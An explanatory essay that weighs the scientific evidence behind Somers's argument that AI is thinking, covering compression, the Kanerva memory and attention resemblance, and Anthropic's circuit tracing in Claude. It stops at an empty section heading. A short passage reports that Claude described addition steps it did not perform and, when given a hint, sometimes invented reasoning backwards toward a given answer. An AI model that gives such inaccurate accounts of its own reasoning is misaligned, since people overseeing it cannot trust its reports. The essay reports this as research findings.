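# The scientific evidence behind James Somers's "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking"

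## What Somers argues and what his critics deny

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. Companies build one by adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts an enormous quantity of human writing well. Linguists, neuroscientists and programmers disagree over whether this procedure can produce understanding. In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, Somers argues that it probably can. The New Yorker put his essay online on 3 November 2025 and printed it in the 10 November issue under the headline "Open Mind".

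James Somers is a programmer. He discloses that his employer, a trading firm, has invested in and works with several A.I. companies, including Anthropic, whose research supplies some of his central evidence. He used to take comfort in the idea that the models only shuffled words, but he has changed his mind. He began using them at work because he feared falling behind, and now sometimes finishes in an evening what used to take him a month.

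### How a language model works

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the strengths of their connections, adds them up, and passes on a result. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters, and the network learns by changing them. In next-token prediction, the model guesses the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text. A procedure called gradient descent compares the guess with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The idea that prediction can measure how well someone knows a language is older than these machines. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had his wife Betty guess a passage from a detective story letter by letter. She got 69 per cent right, as Gleick (2025) recounts in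 *The Parrot in the Machine*.

Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of thousands of dimensions. Training moves words that appear in similar contexts closer together, and some relationships between meanings come to correspond to directions in the space. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a point whose nearest word is "Rome". The Transformer, a 2017 network design that underlies the leading models, adds an operation called attention, which lets the model draw information from earlier positions in a text, weighted by relevance.

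### The argument in steps

Somers writes as a magazine essayist and never numbers his premises, but the argument comes apart into five:

1. "Thinking" covers several things. People may mean a conscious inner monologue, or working through a problem step by step. Somers means understanding, "having a grasp of what's going on", which he regards as mostly unconscious.
2. Understanding is compression, that is, describing data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities in it. He takes this from Eric Baum's book *What Is Thought?* and explains it with a line of best fit. Plot shoe size against height, and a single line stands in for a cloud of points and predicts new ones. The neocortex does something similar with sights and sounds, as when a baby guesses where food will land and adjusts after a wrong guess.
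3. Understanding is also recognition. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls it "seeing as": a grandmaster looks at a chessboard and sees a weak bishop, and a walker sees an eddy in a river as a warning not to cross.
4. Language models do both. Training squeezes a vast body of text into a much smaller set of weights, and a prompt becomes a vector that serves as an address for calling up related concepts.
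5. The insides of the models, and their likeness to brains, bear this out. The evidence here is Anthropic's work on "features" and "circuits" inside its model Claude, a resemblance between the Transformer and Pentti Kanerva's 1988 model of memory, and the testimony of neuroscientists.

The conclusion is hard to avoid if one accepts the two definitions, so the argument depends mostly on them. They are different claims, because a program can do one with little or none of the other, as a zip program does with compression and a bar-code scanner does with recognition. Somers connects them through vectors. In his account, a good compressed description places similar situations close together, and that closeness lets one situation bring another to mind.

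Hofstadter also matters to the essay as a witness, because he spent decades deflating A.I. In 2018 he wrote that Google Translate lacked understanding. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, changed his mind, and he told Somers that such systems could be said to think, "just in a somewhat alien way". He also thinks that current A.I. research "confirms a lot of my ideas", but this makes him unhappy, and he now wishes the mechanisms of creativity would stay a mystery. His reluctance makes his testimony more persuasive. Still, it is the systems' performance that he calls mind-boggling, and Somers does not say which ideas Hofstadter thinks the research confirms, or how.

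Somers limits his claim in several places. He does not believe that ChatGPT has an inner life. He notes that Anthropic's research has not gone through peer review, and wonders whether the resemblance to Kanerva's model moves him too easily. He asks for a "middle kind of skepticism", one that takes current models seriously without supposing that no hard problems remain. The hardest on his list is efficiency, since GPT-4 saw trillions of words in training and a child needs a few million to become fluent. Events in 2026 have overtaken his asides that models "aren't improving that fast" and that the curves of performance against size have begun to flatten. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated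 reasoning...*

### The case against

The critic closest to Somers is the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who also thinks of language models as compression. Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, begins with a Xerox photocopier that saved space by storing a single copy of patches that looked alike. Given a floor plan with three rooms of different sizes, it produced a sharp, legible copy that wrongly labelled all three 14.13 square metres. Chiang regards a chatbot's invented facts as the same kind of artefact, to be expected from a program that discards most of the text and fills the gaps plausibly. He adds that paraphrasing makes a chatbot seem to understand more than it does, because it looks like a student who has grasped the material. If it quoted its sources word for word, it would look like a search engine.

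Somers accepts the JPEG comparison but argues that heavy compression is exactly what produces intelligence. He borrows Chiang's example of a file of a million sums, which is best compressed by working out the rules of arithmetic and writing a calculator. He then quotes, as Chiang's own view, the sentence that the greatest compression comes from understanding the text. In the original, Chiang is reporting the belief of Marcus Hutter, a researcher who offers a prize for compressing Wikipedia, and he goes on to argue that language models had not reached that understanding. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to ten per cent at five digits, apparently because it never carried the one. So the two writers agree about the calculator example but disagree about whether language models have worked out the rules behind their data. GPT-3's arithmetic was decent evidence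 in early 2023 but is no guide to the models of 2026, though the point about paraphrase does not depend on it.

The linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the whole idea that the models think. In their book *The AI Con*, which Gleick reviewed for the New York Review of Books, they call the models "synthetic text extruding machines". In an earlier paper, Bender and her co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together sequences of words by their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers supply the meaning themselves, because people are so used to finding a mind behind language that they find one behind any fluent text. Somers asks how convincing an illusion of understanding has to be before one stops calling it an illusion. For Bender, no illusion would be convincing enough, because such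 a system convinces people whether or not it understands. If she is right, a working sprinkler or a finished program cannot by itself settle whether a model understands, and the evidence from inside the models becomes much more important.

Tyler Austin Harper, reviewing the same book in The Atlantic in June 2025, wrote more flatly that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all" and that they write by guessing statistically which word is likely to come next. Harper also made a moral case, about energy use, displaced workers and the enrichment of the powerful, which Somers concedes may be stronger than the technical one. A later reply in The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), disputes the description of models as next-word guessers. Next-token prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model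 to follow instructions, and reward answers that are accurate or that satisfy users. The writer asked GPT-2, an old model without this later training, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned under fire. This is a fair correction to Harper's account of training, but it does less to answer the philosophical point, because a fully trained chatbot still produces one token at a time, chosen from a list of probabilities. "It guesses the next word" describes the form of that output and leaves open what sort of computation produces the guess.

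More recently, Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, has criticized the term itself, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it covers protein-folding software, chess programs, translation systems and face matching, and that lumping them together creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. She adds that discussions without a working definition risk incoherence. Most of this doesn't apply to Somers, who writes about one technology and says which sense of "thinking" he means.

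In *When it Comes to AI*, the computer scientist Cal Newport praises Somers for examining how language models work and drawing his conclusions from that. He contrasts Somers with the biologist Bret Weinstein, who had compared the models to babies and inferred that they might become conscious. Newport accepts that a fixed network can encode "an impressive amount of understanding", but he also writes that a trained model does not plan. Somers's essay reports evidence to the contrary, from Anthropic's study of how Claude writes rhyming verse.

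### What Baum meant by compression

Somers sums up Baum's *What is Thought?* (MIT Press, 2004) as the idea that understanding is compression, and compression is understanding. The book's claim is more specific. Baum (2004), summarising it for a NASA colloquium, defines meaning as "the computational exploitation of the compact underlying structure of the world". He starts from a result in learning theory that formalises Occam's razor: a compact program that fits enough examples will also handle new ones.

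A short program that passes many random tests has almost certainly captured a real regularity, because only 2ⁿ programs are n bits long and few bad ones would pass by luck. A bad program, one that errs on a tenth of all cases, passes m random tests with probability 0.9ᵐ, so the chance that any bad program of that length passes them all is at most 2ⁿ × 0.9ᵐ. For 100-bit programs and 1,000 tests, that is less than one in a quadrillion. Baum conjectures that the same holds for behaviour in the world. On his account, a program that copes with the world can only be compact if it reuses its own code, and the reusable modules will then correspond to real concepts.

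Baum places the compact program in DNA, with the genome as the source code and the brain running the compiled result. According to Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, Baum puts the effective program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, and estimates very roughly that evolution ran through 10³⁵ creatures to find it. Baum argues that learning within a lifetime is fast because the genome already encodes the hard part. A child learning to talk, for example, mostly attaches labels to modules that are there from the start. When he announced the book, Baum told engineers that building a general artificial intelligence is harder than most people suppose, because evolution rather than the brain did most of the computing.

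Almost none of this appears in the essay. Somers locates the compression in the neocortex and in a lifetime of experience, and he mentions evolution only in one parenthesis, far from where he names Baum. The omission matters because Baum's original theory does not clearly support the case for language models. He held that a network trained only by backpropagation, the standard way of computing the adjustments for gradient descent, cannot improve its own method of learning as evolution did. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, Baum (2008) later defined understanding as the ability to produce programs rapidly for new problems. He also warned that a system that can add knowledge too easily will memorise its examples and fail to generalise.

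The book's reviewers were not persuaded either. Laakso, in *What Is Thought?*, a 2004 review, pointed out that nobody thinks WinZip has captured the meaning of the files it shrinks, and asked why a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things better should be any different. He found no answer in the book, though the calculator example is at least the start of one, since a program that only looks for repeated strings will miss some regularities. Hoare (2004), in *Yes we think, but not like a machine does*, criticized the experimental evidence. Baum had tried to evolve programs that stack coloured blocks in a given order. Imitating natural selection failed completely. Making the programs bid against one another for the right to move worked on problems with hundreds of blocks, but only with a built-in function that counted the blocks already in place. The results on Rubik's cube, without that kind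 of help, were poor. The claim that understanding is compression is best treated as a conjecture loosely based on a good theorem.

### Prediction, compression and the size of DeepSeek

The link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives a word the probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for it, so a word with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes 10. The standard method, arithmetic coding, divides the interval between 0 and 1 among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the symbol that occurs, divides that part again for the next symbol, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text, and a likely text leaves a wide interval that a short number can pick out. A receiver with the same model reverses the steps to recover the text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues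 (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training minimises the average number of bits this code needs, so anyone who trains a model to predict text is also training a compressor.

They also measured how well the compressors work on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia, image patches and recorded speech. The figures below give compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the size of the model.

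| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| Small Transformer (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |

The small Transformer had been trained only on Wikipedia text, and it more than doubled the size of the images. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, compressed images better than both gzip and PNG, a format designed for images, which scored 58.5. That is surprising for a model of text, and it favours Somers because it suggests that large models pick up regularities more general than those of English. The last column supports him less, because Llama 2 turns one gigabyte into fourteen once its weights are counted.

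Somers uses DeepSeek, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, as his illustration. He writes that it trained on many terabytes of data and that the download is one six-hundredth of that size. Published figures for DeepSeek-V3 don't match this ratio. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports 14.8 trillion training tokens. At 4 bytes of text per token, the figure Delétang and colleagues use for large pretrained models, the training text comes to about 59 terabytes. At one byte per parameter, the weights take 671 gigabytes, about one eighty-eighth the size of the text. At two bytes, they take twice that, or about one forty-fourth. To reach one six-hundredth, the file would have to shrink to about 99 gigabytes, little more than one bit per parameter. Somers may have meant a smaller version of the model or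 a larger count of raw data, but he doesn't say.

Chiang's word "lossy" fits the weights alone, because nobody can unpack them and get the training text back. Exact recovery would also require the arithmetic code that corrects the weights' predictions. If DeepSeek-V3 predicted its training text as well as Llama 2 predicted Wikipedia, that code would take up about 5.3 terabytes, and the weights and code together would be about a tenth the size of the original text.

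Delétang and colleagues mention an alternative scheme in which the receiver repeats the training while decoding, so the sender has to count the size of the training script but not of the weights. This makes large networks look like far better compressors, but the appeal to Baum still fails. His theory requires one object that is both small and full of knowledge about the world, and he thinks the genome is that object. A language model has no such object, because the script is small but contains almost no knowledge of the world, and the weights, which contain the knowledge, are about 67,000 times the size of Baum's genome. (A brain is also much bigger than a genome, so the comparison is rough.) This leaves a looser claim, that training forces a model to exploit regularities in its data.

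### Predicting orbits without gravity

Accurate prediction does not show which regularities a model uses, and one experiment found that a model can predict well without what a physicist would call understanding. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a Transformer to predict their positions. It did so accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on the planet. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have done this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each slice of the data.

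They built a general test from this idea. It involves fitting a model to many small invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of some system, then checking whether the model gives matching answers for inputs in the same state and different answers for inputs in different states. On the board game Othello, models tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves as alike, even when the boards differed. Models that did better on such tests also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the underlying state.

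These networks were trained on one narrow kind of sequence, and the result does not transfer directly to a model whose training data includes physics textbooks. The researchers also left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every orbit was a plain ellipse, and a network that had learned Kepler's geometry would have gained little by learning Newton's laws as well. That explanation is rather awkward for the view that understanding is compression, because finding the deeper law helps a compressor only where the law saves bits on the data being compressed.

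Vafa and colleagues did not establish why the network got no further. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), notes that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and examines the cause. Its subtitle attributes the world models that Transformers learn to inductive biases, the leanings a learner has before it has seen much data. Baum had said much the same about children and attributed their biases to the genome.

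## Kanerva's model of memory and the attention mechanism

The second half of Somers's account of understanding is recognition. One of his main pieces of evidence for it is that the attention operation in a Transformer closely resembles, mathematically, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. The Transformer's designers were trying to improve machine translation. If they accidentally arrived at the way the brain remembers, that would be some reason to think that language models work like minds.

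### A memory that works by nearness

Kanerva began with the idea that distances between concepts in the mind correspond to distances between points in a space of very many dimensions. *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models* (Kanerva, 1992) sets out the basic version, in which each point is a string of 1,000 bits. The distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ. An ordinary computer memory has a location for every address, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ addresses of this length, too many for each to have its own location. Kanerva therefore places far fewer locations, say a million, at random in the space.

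To store a word at an address, the memory activates every location within a fixed radius of that address and adds the word to each of them. A location has one counter for each bit of the word. A 1 raises the counter and a 0 lowers it, so the location keeps a running total of everything written nearby. To read, the memory activates every location within the same radius of a cue and adds up their counters, position by position. It outputs a 1 where the total is positive and a 0 elsewhere. A cue close to the original address activates many of the same locations, and their copies of the stored word outweigh everything else in the totals.

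This works because points in a high-dimensional space are almost all far apart. Two random strings of 1,000 bits differ in about 500 places, just as 1,000 coin tosses give about 500 heads, with a standard deviation of √250, or about 16. A radius of 451 bits is about three standard deviations below 500, so it takes in only about one location in a thousand, as Jaeckel (1989) notes in *An Alternative Design for a Sparse Distributed Memory*. A cue with 100 wrong bits is still far closer to the right address than to any unrelated one.

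In Kanerva's example, the radius is 447 and the memory holds 10,000 random words. Each word goes into about 445 locations, and two unrelated addresses share only 0.2 locations on average. Reading at a word's own address retrieves 445 copies of it, plus about 2,000 stray copies of other words, whose 1s and 0s mostly cancel. By his formula, the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 53, so the signal is eight times as large. The tradeoff is low capacity, as he recommends storing only one to five words per hundred locations.

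He also ran two demonstrations. In the first, he stored nine pictures of a circle, each with a fifth of its bits corrupted. When he used a tenth corrupted picture as a cue, the memory returned a fairly clean circle, and when he used that circle as the next cue, it returned a nearly perfect one. In the second, he stored the Roman numerals I to VI, using each as the address for the next, so that starting with III retrieved IV, then V, then VI. Kanerva compares this to hearing a familiar tune from the middle and recalling the rest.

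In his foreword to Kanerva's 1988 book, which Somers quotes, Hofstadter called the model "a revelation" and said it was the first research that let him "glimpse the distant goal of understanding how the brain works as a whole". Somers explains that Hofstadter saw in it something like a machine for "seeing as", a way for neurons to recall the right old situation when a new one arises. For example, a chess position that nobody has seen before has an address near those of certain old games, so the model can retrieve those games without searching through all the others.

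### From overlapping circles to attention

Attention uses vectors of ordinary numbers instead of bits. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, which is the cue, a key, which is the address, and a value, which is the content. It then compares the current query q with the key kᵢ of each token available to it and blends the values vᵢ:

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(β q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β q·kⱼ)

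The term q·k is larger when the two vectors point the same way, and if all the vectors have length 1, it is a similarity between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. This way of turning scores into weights is called the softmax. The number β sets how strongly attention favours the best match. When β is 10, a memory with similarity 0.9 gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of one with similarity 0.5.

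In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) derived nearly the same formula from Kanerva's model. Reading from this memory also produces a weighted blend of the stored words. Each word counts once for every location that both its address and the cue activate, so its weight is the number of locations in the overlap between two high-dimensional spheres of the same radius, one around the cue and one around the word's address. The table gives the number of possible locations in that overlap for 64-bit addresses and a radius of 5, one of the settings in the paper.

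| Bits between cue and stored address | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations in both circles | 8,303,633 | 1,274,786 | 231,076 | 36,022 | 4,102 | 252 | 0 |

Over the first three steps, every two extra bits of distance divide the overlap by about six, and dividing by a constant factor at each step is exponential decay. The overlap shrinks faster at greater distances and is zero beyond twice the radius, but the weights there are too small to matter much. A distance of d bits out of n corresponds to a similarity of 1 − 2d/n, so weights that decay exponentially with distance grow exponentially with similarity, as they do in the softmax.

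The derivation shows that some value of β makes attention behave like Kanerva's memory, but not that trained models use such a value. Bricken and Pehlevan checked this using figures that other researchers gave them from Transformers trained on five translation tasks. These Transformers used a variant of attention that fixes the lengths of queries and keys at 1 and learns β. Their attention heads, which are separate copies of the operation running side by side, had learned values from 10 to 25. The best radius for Kanerva's memory depends on its purpose, and each radius implies a β. The learned values fell among the β values for these different purposes, in the region that suits noisy cues and a clean signal, and well below the 35.5 that would store the most memories.

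GPT-2 has no learned β, so they had to infer one. They ran eight texts through two sizes of the model and took each head's largest score. Nearly all of these scores were between 3 and 12. They are lower bounds, because a head's best possible match may not have appeared in the texts.

I would not read much into the agreement over β, a more sceptical reader might say, and the arithmetic is on that reader's side.

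In 64 dimensions, with a β of 5, a thousand random keys together outweigh a perfect match by about eight to one. With a β of 10, the perfect match outweighs all of them by ten to one. Any lookup built on exponentials needs roughly this much sharpness to pick one item out of many, whether or not it resembles Kanerva's. The reference points also assume that the memories are random, and Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge that a trained model's memories are far from random.

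The derivation also requires vectors of equal length, which ordinary Transformers do not guarantee. Fixing the lengths of queries and keys had brought modest gains on small datasets, which slightly supports the theory. Bricken and Pehlevan then trained a GPT-2 with values of fixed length as well, and its performance did not change. In the ordinary GPT-2 they found something that has no equivalent in Kanerva's memory, tokens with low attention weights but very long value vectors, which contribute far more to the blend than their weights suggest.

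Somers learned of the result from an interview with Trenton Bricken, whom he introduces as an Anthropic researcher. He doesn't name the interview, but the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024) fits his description. Somers doesn't mention that Bricken wrote the 2021 paper at Harvard, as its first author, so a reader could easily mistake Bricken's summary of his own work for an outsider's observation.

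On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken went further than the paper, suggesting that most intelligence is pattern matching and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do a great deal of it. When the host asked about Sherlock Holmes, who seems to deduce as well as associate, Bricken agreed that the deduction was probably just association at a higher level. This is much closer to the claim Somers's argument needs, but the mathematics covers only a single lookup. Somers suspects that he is "too easily moved" here. He also describes the convergence as one with "an Anthropic model", but the paper did not test one.

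### What a single lookup leaves out

Kanerva meant his model to describe long-term memory, whereas attention looks things up only in the current text. Bricken and Pehlevan propose that a Transformer's long-term memory is in its feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and hold about two-thirds of the parameters. They cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced these layers with a permanent set of learned keys and values without reducing performance. This is a reasonable answer, though it rests on that experiment rather than the derivation. They have no such answer for the problem that stacked layers pose, which is that a Transformer has to construct its own addresses and contents after the first layer, while in Kanerva's memory these exist before anything is stored.

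The larger gap is that Kanerva's model doesn't explain where the addresses come from. His memory finds whatever is near the cue, so it is useful only if similar experiences already have similar addresses. Peter Denning, who worked at the same NASA institute, called finding such codes "a research problem" in *A View of Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory* (1986). Kanerva warned against reading the circle demonstration as a claim that people recognise circles from stored retinal images. Two chess positions with the same weak bishop may have few pieces on the same squares, so most of the "seeing as" happens when they are given neighbouring addresses, before the memory retrieves anything. A Transformer learns its addresses in training, so it resembles Kanerva's model in how it retrieves information but not in how it assigns addresses, which is the part that looks most like understanding.

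Somers illustrates what training puts into those addresses with a word sum, in which "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" leads to "Rome". The regularity is real, but the usual procedure excludes the three input words when it searches for the word nearest the result. Without that rule, the nearest word is often one of the three.

### Which part of the brain?

Kanerva found the closest match to his model in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control fine movement. Its granule cells, which number in the billions in a cat, would be the locations. Their connections to the Purkinje cells, which carry the output, would be the counters. He acknowledged that a location in the basic model compares the whole address with its own, while a granule cell receives only three to five inputs. Bricken and Pehlevan add that Purkinje cells can store the time intervals associated with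 a memory, which the model does not explain.

Somers's other comparison is with the neocortex, a different structure from the cerebellum, so the two comparisons support each other less than the essay implies. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Bricken defended the cerebellum comparison by saying that the cerebellum contains 70 per cent of the brain's neurons and is active in almost every brain-imaging study, including one of something like next-word prediction. This is a good reason to think that the cerebellum does more than control muscles, but it is not evidence that it uses Kanerva's method to do so.

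The attention formula can also be derived without Kanerva's model. Earlier researchers had derived it from modern Hopfield networks, another kind of associative memory, in which a corrupted pattern settles into the nearest stored one. That result helped prompt Bricken and Pehlevan's work. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) derives attention from kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts the value at a new point by averaging the known values, with more weight on the nearer ones. If the weights follow a bell curve and all the keys and queries have length 1, the result is exactly softmax attention, whereas the match with Kanerva's model is approximate. Kernel regression is a more flexible way of fitting data than Somers's line of best fit, and it is not considered a theory of the mind.

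Santos and colleagues also cite evidence that the neocortex recalls a few well-separated memories at a time, while softmax gives some weight to every item. They study versions of attention that give distant items no weight. Kanerva's circles stop overlapping at a certain distance, so in this respect they are closer to those versions than to ordinary attention.

The best case that this resemblance matters is *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025). It describes attention, Kanerva's model and Hopfield networks as variants of one scheme, which compares a cue with stored keys and returns a blend of the matching values. It proposes that the brain uses this scheme too, with keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex. Storing keys and values separately allows the keys to be easy to tell apart and the values to stay faithful to what happened.

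Several findings about memory fit this proposal. People can report whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it, as would happen if the key matched before the value was retrieved. A week after learning to fear one enclosure, rats also freeze in a different one. Briefly returning them to the first enclosure makes them distinguish the two again, unless their hippocampus is damaged. In birds that hide food, researchers found distinct patterns of hippocampal activity for more than 100 hiding places, and the patterns returned when the birds retrieved the food.

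Gershman and colleagues also trained a small network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and then to tell T-shirts from trousers. After the second task, its accuracy on the digits fell from about 99 per cent to about 9 per cent. When they amplified the traces that the first task had left in the weights, the network could sort digits again without retraining. The memory had become inaccessible but had not been erased, and they interpret much human forgetting the same way.

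This supports Somers better than the cerebellum does, because it draws on how people and animals remember. But Gershman and colleagues call the connections "speculative", and most of their evidence comes from experiments that other scientists designed for other purposes. The family is also very large, because any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a key-value memory, as Irie and other co-authors had earlier proved. That is why the little network could serve as an example. The family that may include both brains and language models therefore also includes a program that can only tell T-shirts from trousers.

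## What Anthropic found inside Claude

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for more direct evidence of whether language models reason, since a resemblance to models of memory can't show this. They trace how a particular answer forms inside Claude, then alter the process to see whether the answer changes. Somers relies on their results to support his claims that models combine what they know in several steps and that they plan ahead.

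### From neurons to features

An individual artificial neuron is usually hard to interpret, because it responds to several unrelated things. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they can't give each concept a neuron of its own. To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, often one called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a longer but mostly empty list:

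z = f(Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c

Here x is the vector of activity at one token, z is the longer list, and f is a simple function that sets weak entries to zero. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring x̂ as close as possible to x while keeping nearly every entry of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one concept, which researchers identify by reading the passages that activate that feature most strongly.

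Researchers can also set an entry of z to a high value and feed the result back into the model. In 2024 Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, producing "Golden Gate Claude" (Willison, 2025). Somers writes that one user who asked for a chocolate-cake recipe got a list of ingredients that included a quarter-cup of dry fog and a cup of warm seawater. This showed that the feature influenced the output in the way its label implied. It was not evidence of reasoning, because a machine that worked purely by word association would also mention fog and seawater if it were pushed towards the bridge.

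### Tracing a single answer

Reasoning would require features to act on one another in a useful order. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) looked for such circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), describes the method.

The researchers first built a more readable replacement for the model by training a network with 30 million features to reproduce the output of Claude's feed-forward layers. They kept the original attention operation, copying its weights for each prompt. They added an error term, which they cannot interpret, wherever the replacement still differed from the original. For each prompt, they then drew a graph showing how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others and, through them, the answer. They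 pruned the minor features and grouped similar ones by hand.

Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers intervened on the same features in Claude itself, after deciding how to label and group them. They gave the most weight to changes in Claude's output, because their technique guarantees some of the agreement among the internal features.

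Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The graph contained a two-step route to this answer, which Claude would not have needed if it had simply memorised the answer from a similar sentence. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that lead it to name a capital, it completed the sentence with something else. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

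A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that result, because no part of the link represents Texas. Claude also had such a link, and the graph shows it running alongside the longer route. Hanna and Ameisen note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that circuits for multi-step questions look similar in Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller open model from Google.

Each step is still an association, either between a city and its state or between a state and its capital. But Claude chained the two, using the result of the first step, a state the prompt never mentioned, as the input to the second. This is reasoning in a modest sense, and "only statistical association" is a poor description of it, though it fairly describes each step.

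The concepts are also fairly abstract. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, Claude used many of the same features each time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in all three languages.

### Addition without carrying

When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Claude answered 95, the number ending in 5 nearest to 92. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

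Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning the two skills separately. It learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but it learns to do arithmetic without such guidance. So a model's description of its own reasoning is poor evidence of how it reasons, and so is its longer written reasoning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude was given a hard maths problem and a hint at the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and invented steps that would lead to that answer.

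The addition circuit complicates Somers's use of the calculator example. Chiang had suspected that GPT-3 never carried the one, and Claude didn't carry it either in the circuit the researchers found. Instead, it combined an estimate with a memorised table.

But Claude also used the table outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year of publication. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Nothing in the reference looks like a sum, so an association with plus signs would not explain this. Claude had learned a way to add that it could reuse in different contexts, though it was not the textbook method.

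### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The researchers gave Claude the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". By the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Claude to choose words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

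When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, Claude wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. Working back from the word "like", Lindsey and colleagues found that the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, the kind that come before "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude used a transition that suited "habit" instead. Somers needs planning in this sense, where the model uses the later word to choose the earlier ones. A model could also hold a rhyme ready from the start and still write the rest of the line without regard to it.

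Anthropic's researchers also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal and not only the word.

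Somers describes the circuit as what happens when someone asks Claude to finish a couplet, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tool missed such features in the other poems, or Claude doesn't always plan. They also report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. Even in these examples, they believe they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The experiment shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

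### Rhymes in open models

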